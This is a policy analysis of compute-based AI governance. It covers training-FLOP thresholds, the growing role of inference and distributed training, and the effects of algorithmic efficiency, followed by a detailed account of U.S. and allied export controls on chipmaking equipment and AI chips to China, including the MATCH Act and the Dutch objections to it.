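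The compute used for notable models grew about 4.5-fold a year up to 2024. Had that trend continued from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a notable model three years later would have used roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twenty times as much as most of the 2026 Claude models. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes a similar outside guess by Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall compute supply that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP.

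A lab's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By a rough calculation, that many chips running at 30% of peak speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. A training run of that size is about 1% of what they could do in a year, and the rest goes to customers, experiments, failed attempts and generating data.

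backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news really bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. But the statement says "most", so the biggest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov replied that it is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov added that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods need a third as much, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

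Kaplan goes further than the 2026 figures. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even without limiting the pace of its own research. Nesov's guess and Kaplan's forecast could both come true, since a lab may choose a larger run than it needs.

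A lab that kept every training run below 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California and New York, however capable its models were. Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. That would close the gap for now, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in about fifteen months.

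### Computing after training

Training thresholds count operations only until a model is finished, but developers increasingly get better results by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

Reasoning models are the clearest case because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and each extra token takes compute. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A model of that size would use about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP on a plain 500-token answer. If it wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 100 separate attempts, it would use about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is 4,000 times as much, but still only about eight minutes of computing on one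 H100.

Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment, but the trade-off is real. The developer uses less compute in training but more on every question. The extra compute matters little to someone with a single dangerous question but adds up for a company serving millions of people.

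The second change is reinforcement learning. The laws count its compute, but it has weakened the link between the size of pretraining, a model's first training stage, and what the finished model can do. Kaplan's post gives figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after that stage. 机器之心 lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

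| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 started from almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but ended up performing far better. They also outperformed GPT-4.5, whose pretraining was clearly better. A limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November as one basis for common limits, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, and thinks that could be more dangerous.

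The best score on Epoch AI's own index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and labs turned to reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in the same month, but their method is prone to false alarms. In tests on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average.

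The third change is the use of many agents at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people chose the problem and how to score it. Even so, the lab had replaced some of its researchers' labour with inference.

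### Why bulk control may become more valuable

All of this inference has to run on chips. If a model had ten times as many active weights as V3 and each copy produced 50 tokens a second without a break, an H100 could run at most about eight copies, and memory speed would lower that number. Running 100,000 such agents would take at least 12,500 H100s and 15 MW of power. A government that controls the sale of chips, or the clouds that rent them, can therefore limit how many agents a company or state can run, even after the government has lost control of who can train the model.

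Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That suggests controlling a developer's total compute use instead of the compute used in a single run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs regularly disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that a cap then shift compute away from research on making models more capable. In their example disclosure, 64% of a lab's compute goes to such research and 19% to customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year, which they consider too short to be a solution in itself. A first, voluntary precedent is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*,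 which includes compute allocation among three measurements the company has begun to publish.

An audit of the total compute used for capability research would be harder to evade by splitting or relabelling runs, but someone would have to decide which experiments count. An experiment that makes one model cheaper to serve may also make the next model better.

Inference is also harder to supervise than training. A large training run is one long job for one identifiable customer, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that the technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls built into it.

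The shift to inference most weakens rules that apply only to a lab's training runs, and it makes chipmakers and cloud providers more important for controlling large-scale use.

### One run at many sites

Most of the evidence that outsiders can gather about AI, such as cooling towers and grid connections, comes from large sites. Distributed training would let a developer train a model without a large site by dividing the run among several clusters. Each cluster trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the developer merges what the copies have learned.

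Training one model across separate clusters is difficult because the clusters must merge their copies of it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Inside a data center, an H100's link to other chips can move that much in about a second, while an internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would take more than thirteen minutes. A training step may take only seconds, so clusters that had to merge after every step would spend nearly all their time waiting. Instead, each cluster can work alone for many steps, then compress what it sends. The copies diverge in the meantime, so the run may need more total compute to reach the same result.

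A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need at least fifty clusters of 1,000 H100s for eleven weeks. Each cluster would draw little more than a megawatt, small enough to fit in an existing server hall, and the developer could rent each one from a different company, to which it would look like an ordinary customer. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, two clusters would be enough two years later.

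Barnett considers several responses. A government could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, which works because every cluster must hold its own copy of the model. It could also lower the size at which monitoring starts, but it would then have to inspect many more buildings. Internet providers might look for the regular bursts of traffic that merging creates, although a competent adversary could disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for the operations directly.

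Splitting a training run across many small clusters weakens controls on data centers and clouds the most, because satellite monitoring and customer checks both depend on a run being large in one place. It weakens chip controls much less, because fifty small clusters need at least as many chips as one big one for the same run. A government that has counted chips since they left the fab would still notice that 50,000 were missing, even if it didn't know where they were.

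### Who gains from cheaper training

Every gain in algorithmic efficiency lets more developers afford a given capability (the access effect) and lets a developer that already has a great deal of compute get a better model from it (the performance effect). People who think controls on compute will fail usually cite the access effect, and the main counterargument is the performance effect.

The formula that Ho and colleagues used makes the reply precise. If two developers use the same algorithms but one has more compute, b is the same for both and cancels out:

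C₁ − C₂ = k × ln(F₁ / F₂)

With 100 times as much compute and k at 0.168, the richer developer leads by 0.77 on the capability scale, about the distance from GPT-4o to o3. That lead stays the same however much the algorithms improve. Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines work by changing the ratio F₁ / F₂, so shared gains in efficiency do not undo them, whereas training thresholds depend on F itself.

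There is some evidence that efficiency gains favor developers with the most compute even more than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold at a very small scale, 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with a standard estimate of 22,000-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 into a factor of 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on scale and a factor of about 2.6 from changes that help at every scale. If so, a developer with few chips would not get the same savings by copying the leaders' methods. The 10¹⁶ FLOP comparison is less relevant to a serious competitor, though, because an H100 performs that many operations in about half a minute.

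The leaders can also use their compute to find the next improvement. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This kind of speed-up means a lab needs fewer chips, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of operations, so a threshold in FLOP could miss it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that outside estimates can also miss the engineering that keeps ever larger clusters busy.

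The performance effect protects a lead but doesn't keep a particular capability scarce. In the same example, the developer with a hundredth of the compute reaches the leader's current level after about 2.6 years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, 4.2 years if it falls threefold and 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold. These figures assume the developer gets the leader's algorithms as they appear. The delay would be longer if the leader kept them secret, and would end if the model's weights were published.

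How useful the delay is depends on what the leaders do with it. In software security, they can use it to find flaws first. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks of work with outside organizations, although patching them then became the bottleneck. The delay is less useful where defences take longer than that to develop, as they might against a new pathogen.

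The same distinction applies to the export controls on China. At 30% of peak speed, the roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that, a Chinese lab that cannot match them more likely lacks the methods, and the compute to discover them, than the chips for the final run. The controls can still slow a rival's research and limit the number of agents it runs, but they cannot keep it below a fixed level of capability for long.

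Barnett warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 running for a year at 30% of its peak performs about 10²² operations. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall to that level in a little over five years if it dropped sixfold a year, or a little over eight if it dropped threefold. It could take much longer if efficiency gains shrink at small scales, as the evidence from 10¹⁶ FLOP suggests they do.

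## Excludability in chipmaking: equipment controls on China since 2022

Export controls on AI chips work only if the target country cannot make enough of its own. China's ability to make them depends mostly on access to chipmaking machines. A government can stop a company from selling these machines or from servicing those it has already sold. Servicing bans have no equivalent for AI chips, because a buyer can run an Nvidia chip for years without Nvidia's help, while a lithography machine needs its maker's spare parts, software and engineers for as long as it runs.

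### What a fab can do without EUV

The Rayleigh criterion shows how far ordinary DUV light can go. With k₁ at 0.28, close to the practical limit for a single exposure, the best DUV machines print lines about 40 nanometres wide and EUV machines print lines of about 11. With a gap of equal width beside each line, the DUV pattern repeats every 80 nanometres. The densest wiring on TSMC's 7-nanometre chips repeats every 40 nanometres, and on its 5-nanometre chips roughly every 30. (The names of chip generations are labels and no longer match any real dimension.)

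A fab without EUV closes the gap with multiple patterning. One common version works like this:

1. The fab prints lines that repeat every 80 nanometres in a temporary material.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where there was one line, so the pattern repeats every 40 nanometres.
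4. A second round on those walls brings the repeat down to 20 nanometres.

One round is therefore enough for 7-nanometre wiring, while 5-nanometre wiring needs two. Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and further exposures must then cut the lines to shape, positioned to within a couple of nanometres. These extra steps raise costs and cause more defects.

Defects hurt AI chips far more than phone chips, because AI chips are so large. In the simplest model of chip yield, defects fall on the wafer at random and one is enough to ruin a chip:

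Yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a phone-sized chip (1 cm²) | Yield of an H100-sized chip (8.1 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% |

A fab whose defect rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimeter would lose about a tenth of its working phone chips but more than half of its working AI chips. Designers reduce the loss by building in spare cores and switching off faulty ones. Even so, a fab that can supply a popular phone may struggle to supply a data center. A Chinese phone with an advanced chip is therefore weak evidence that the controls on AI have failed.

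### How the controls widened

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC lapse, under American pressure |
| October 2022 | United States | Requires licences for tools going to Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or advanced memory, and restricts Americans from helping those fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
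| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims authority over some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts HBM and two dozen more types of tool, and adds 140 organizations to the Entity List |
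| January 2025 | United States | Tells contract fabs to presume that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips |
| November 2026 | United States | Narrows the ways to overcome that presumption |

Immersion machines, the most advanced DUV tools, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the optics gather more light.

Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend in the controls as expansion, "albeit in fits and starts". Three governments adopted the controls one after another, which gave Chinese fabs some advance warning and time to stock up. Almost a year passed between the American rule of October 2022 and the first Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines, and older models stayed available for longer. A congressional investigation reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading foreign toolmakers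 in 2024, about two-thirds more than in 2022.

The October 2022 rule also provided an early test of withdrawing service. Within days, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory. YMTC survived, though it could still buy from suppliers in other countries. The bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026 named it among companies trying to make advanced chips.

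BIS's December 2024 limit on HBM was low enough to cover every type then in production, but it applied only to memory sold separately, so China could still import HBM already attached to a processor that was itself legal to export. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in April 2025 that some buyers were importing these packages to remove the memory.

### Chips that foreign fabs make for Chinese designers

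A Chinese chip designer doesn't need a Chinese fab if it can order from a better one abroad. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuitry) made by TSMC. The die was traced to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered from TSMC. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November 2024 the US government told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

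Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in March 2025, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies that ended up with Huawei. Huawei's later 910C combines two such dies, so two million would make a million 910Cs before any losses in packaging. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.76 H100-equivalents each, that is about 760,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger data center. The control failed because TSMC did not know who its customer was working for, not because TSMC sold Huawei a machine or gave it access to a process.

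BIS's answer was the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, which gave a fab three ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is restricted:

1. The designer is on a list of approved companies or has a provisional status called "authorized".
2. The fab packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count instead.

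An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a leading phone chip about 20 billion, so the limit separates the two fairly well. The rule uses transistor counts because a fab can estimate them from the design it is printing, whereas it relies partly on the customer to know the chip's speed. Counting the transistors in the finished package stops a designer from getting around the limit by ordering several small dies and having someone else join them.

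These routes still relied on attestation, and a front company could locate itself wherever the rules were easiest. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had also dropped a Singapore customer, PowerAIR, after reviewing its clients. Since 19 November 2026, designers in any destination where AI chips need a licence have had fewer ways to overcome the presumption, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The agency wants to oversee companies from certain countries that try to use advanced fabs in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies based on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. The same rule added Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to the destinations where AI chips need a licence, so a customer like PowerAIR there should now face more scrutiny.

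This control is easier to enforce than a control on chips that have already been sold, because only a few fabs can make such dies and each order takes months. It is also relatively hard to evade a second time, because TSMC has more to lose from another scandal than from turning away a chip designer it has doubts about. The main effect on Chinese companies is that they order from SMIC instead.

### What Chinese fabs produce

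SMIC has kept advancing without EUV. In December 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip with a new process. TechInsights described the process as an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, still clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC has mass-produced 5-nanometre chips since 2020.

Estimates of SMIC's yield differ by chip and date. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. AEI's 2026 estimate, as low as 20%, is for the newer 5-nanometre process. Yields tend to rise as a fab gains practice with a process and fall when it moves to a denser one, so both figures may be right.

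Estimates of total output vary even more, partly because some count chips and others count dies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's figures were targets. But even Huawei's target is small by world standards. If each die is counted as half a 910C, 1.6 million dies would equal roughly 610,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped more computing power than that in Google's TPUs in about four weeks of the third quarter of 2026. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 dies may be faster than this conversion assumes, but probably not by enough to change the comparison.

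The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit Huawei's AI chip production more than the supply of dies does. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that China had obtained about 13 million stacks before the ban took hold, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. In September 2025 it estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000. If Huawei used all 1.6 million planned dies in 910Cs, it would make 800,000 of them a year and need 6.4 million stacks. The stockpile would last about two years at that rate. After that, domestic supply would have to be about three times CXMT's projected 2026 output.

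Huawei is trying to get around this with memory of its own design. In September 2025 it announced two versions for the Ascend 950, with bandwidths of 1,600 and 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. Huawei's figures were specifications for future products and are little evidence of how many stacks anyone can make.

### The machines already in China

China already has a large stock of lithography machines. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that about 350 advanced immersion machines, worth over $25 billion, operate there. Its author writes under a pseudonym and reports 30 years of work in chip lithography.

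By a rough calculation, AI chips need only a small part of that stock. An Ascend 910B die covers about 665 square millimetres, so some 80 fit on a wafer. If only 20% worked, each wafer would yield 16 good dies, and Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers a year. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, that makes four million exposures a year. A scanner that handles 200 wafers an hour around the clock makes about 1.75 million, so two or three scanners could be enough. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be under a tenth of the 350.

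China's fabs use most of their scanners for other products, and real production lines run less smoothly than the calculation assumes. It still suggests that ending sales of immersion machines would not, by itself, do much to reduce the number of AI chips China can make. The lack of EUV machines limits that number by lowering yield and raising cost, and the supply of HBM and other tools also limits it. To reduce output from the scanners China already has, a government would have to stop them from working.

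FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, supports a ban on servicing DUV machines in China. It says these machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and describes the equipment as the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain. It expects a ban to make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years.

@lithos_graphein expects the opposite. Once ASML had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese toolmaker would be free to service them and study them part by part. In this view, the data each scanner generates about its own operation would be even more valuable. ASML uses that data to improve its next model, and the fabs running the scanners cannot see it. A toolmaker that had it could learn to build scanners itself.

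The two predictions concern different periods. A fleet could deteriorate over the first few years while Chinese engineers studied it, then recover once they could make spare parts. Whether the ban was worthwhile would depend on how long the fleet took to recover, and neither side offers a tested estimate. The YMTC case is some evidence against a rapid collapse. But a Chinese company could physically take its scanner apart today, and a ban would mainly remove its reason not to.

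### Chinese scanners and the search for EUV

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China moved from prototypes of its own immersion DUV machines to production, aiming for limited commercial use. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) suggests this may be the start of a second semiconductor supply chain.

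There is good reason to wait for evidence from working fabs, because a good machine is not enough to make chipmakers switch suppliers. @lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will have its own version of the restricted immersion scanners by 2030, and uses Nikon as the comparison. Nikon builds scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced fabs. The comparison is limited because the Chinese government can press SMIC to accept a new supplier, while TSMC can refuse to try one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers.

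The gap is much wider in EUV. That December, Reuters also reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early in 2025. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, although the Shenzhen team has the advantage of knowing that the method works.

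In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a company founded in 2024, showed a prototype light source for such a machine in Shanghai, with 90% Chinese parts and an output of 15 watts. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). Power largely determines how many wafers a machine can expose in an hour, so a 15-watt machine would expose about 6% as many as the 2018 model.

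Langdao's prototype uses a 1,000-watt laser to make the plasma and turns a little over 2% of that energy into EUV light. At 2%, a 250-watt source would need a 12,500-watt laser. It would also have to run continuously for months, and Langdao claims a little over 100 hours. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that these are company specifications and may not describe the unit on display. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production, and a scanner also needs mirrors, a wafer stage and software to match. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) concludes that China is still far behind ASML.

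The Dutch refusal of 2019 has lasted more than seven years and will probably last several more. The other controls are newer, and the equipment they cover has closer substitutes.

### The MATCH Act

A group of American lawmakers wants to close the remaining gaps by statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, has sponsors from both parties, as does the companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The House version as introduced on 2 April would work as follows:

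1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese facilities that the act covers. The equipment must include every immersion DUV machine, however accurately it aligns.
2. They ask allies that make such equipment to adopt matching controls, including a ban on servicing at the listed facilities.
3. After 150 days, they either certify that every such ally has complied or give Congress a list of those that have not.
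4. For the countries on that list, the United States imposes the controls itself. It can claim jurisdiction over the machines, restrict the use of American components in them, or both.

The threat in the last step is credible because ASML makes the light sources for its scanners in San Diego, so Washington could withhold a vital part as well as claim authority over the whole machine. Servicing covers almost anything an engineer might do, in person or remotely, from repairs and software updates to training and maintenance advice. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

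Beyond the tools it names, the bill covers equipment only if no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The July 2026 news would not end coverage of immersion DUV machines, because the bill names them. Agencies would make the comparison as of the date of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not lift a control before the act expired after five years.

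The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act* page. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) contains the main changes.

| Provision | As introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
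| Sales to listed Chinese facilities | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing at those facilities | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

The last change to servicing has a limited effect, because the substitute text also requires agencies to certify every year that they review servicing applications under the same presumption of refusal. TrendForce (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the revision dropped nationwide limits on some etching tools but kept one on ASML's immersion machines. The substitute text also tells agencies to consider components such as DUV light sources, optics and lasers. These parts matter to Chinese toolmakers, so controlling them would slow the development of Chinese replacement tools as well as the fabs.

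Sponsors then turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year and can carry measures that might stall alone. In June Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the House bill, put its provisions into an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July the House passed its defense bill for 2027 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By late November the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's defense bill, in a version that, according to @lithos_graphein, bans all immersion sales to China and ends servicing. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days, which suggests that the committee's longer deadline might not survive. As of 5 December 2026 Congress had not passed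 the act.

### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales since 2019, so its objection to the US bill is partly about who sets the restrictions. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The government had already called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

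ASML also has money at stake, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Sjoerdsma warned that the company might not be able to do business in China at all.

The MATCH Act's supporters give the Dutch some grounds to suspect a commercial motive. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, promises to "level the global playing field" for American technology. American toolmakers have faced stricter limits on their business in China than their foreign rivals, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. The committee substitute also forbids any waiver that would harm the technological leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. But the complaint about unequal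 rules is also fair, because a control that only American companies obey costs them sales without denying China the tool.

The Netherlands was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the MATCH Act, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters. If the bill passes, the Dutch plan to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten intended to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He also announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

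The EU has few ways to protect ASML from an American rule that covers its machines because they contain American components. But Washington also depends on Dutch cooperation, which has kept EUV machines out of China without an American statute. If a dispute over immersion machines made the Dutch less willing to help, the United States could weaken its EUV control, the most effective it has, by pushing for tighter limits on less important equipment.

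### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The Dutch parliament's main argument goes beyond sovereignty. Its members warned Congress in a letter that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML makes the same case, and considers the MATCH Act a bad idea that would accelerate China's own toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report. ASML would lose billions from the bill, which is a reason to treat its view with caution but doesn't refute the argument.

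The usual reply to the claim that the controls caused China's drive to replace foreign chip technology is that the drive began before them. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its industrial plan "Made in China 2025", published in 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components. According to @lithos_graphein, its failed attempts at advanced lithography go back nearly two decades. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* refers to a report on the legal and illegal ways China builds up its chip industry, and that report recommends the MATCH Act.

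This reply shows that Beijing's ambition came before the controls, but the dispute is about the speed of progress. The controls changed the behaviour of Chinese fabs. Before 2022, a fab that could buy the best foreign machine had little reason to help a local toolmaker improve a worse one, whatever the government wanted. Local toolmakers now have customers who cannot go elsewhere, and they learn something from every machine they install. Money alone had not given them those customers or that experience.

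The controls also deprive Chinese toolmakers of foreign components, engineers and software, and the MATCH Act would extend these restrictions to any Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. Ten of the fifteen Chinese companies named in the original bill make tools or related systems. The controls therefore raise demand for Chinese machines while making good ones harder to build, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the tool. Chinese substitutes are developing most slowly in lithography. In etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already had competitive products, a ban is more likely to help them win customers.

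@lithos_graphein uses the same reasoning to argue, unusually, for continuing to sell China some immersion scanners. As long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML, the argument goes, no Chinese rival will get into advanced production, and the chips China makes with those machines will gradually become obsolete. That may underrate the Chinese government's ability to order its fabs to buy local equipment. Still, a complete ban has the drawback of removing Chinese toolmakers' strongest competitor from their home market.

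House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast, however, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. The first claim is overstated, since SMIC is making chips with scanners it already has.

Much of the disagreement is about when the advantage will matter. If the next three to five years decide who leads in AI, a servicing ban that cut China's output in that period could be justified even if it led to a stronger Chinese toolmaker in the 2030s. If the contest lasts for decades, giving up control of the technology for a few years of lower Chinese output looks like a mistake. @lithos_graphein says that Washington has time on its side and attributes the hurry to a belief that artificial general intelligence is imminent. Someone who holds that belief could accept every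 technical point in @lithos_graphein's essay and still support the ban.

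## Excludability in AI chips: export licences, diversion and smuggling

Chinese fabs can make only a fraction of the AI chips that Chinese companies want, so those companies also buy Nvidia's, legally or not. BIS controls both chips and chipmaking tools with licences, but chips are much harder to keep from buyers. ASML ships a few dozen EUV machines a year, and each takes several cargo planes to deliver. Nvidia sells millions of accelerators a year, and a server holding eight of them fits on a pallet. The server's owner can resell it years later without Nvidia's knowledge.

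### How a licence works for a finished chip

1. The exporter classifies the chip by its TPP and performance density.
2. It checks whether the destination or the buyer triggers a licence requirement. H100s bound for a German company need no licence unless the company has a Chinese parent.
3. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter tells BIS who will buy, receive and use the chips, how many there are and what they are for. BIS consults other departments and decides under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means it will nearly always refuse, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open.
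4. The exporter files the shipment's details with the government before the chips leave. BIS can later inspect the site where they should be.

Export licensing stops an honest seller but does much less to stop a buyer who gets chips lawfully in a country where no licence is needed and then ships them to China. American law still applies to the chips after a resale, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case usually depends on another government agreeing to extradite the suspect.

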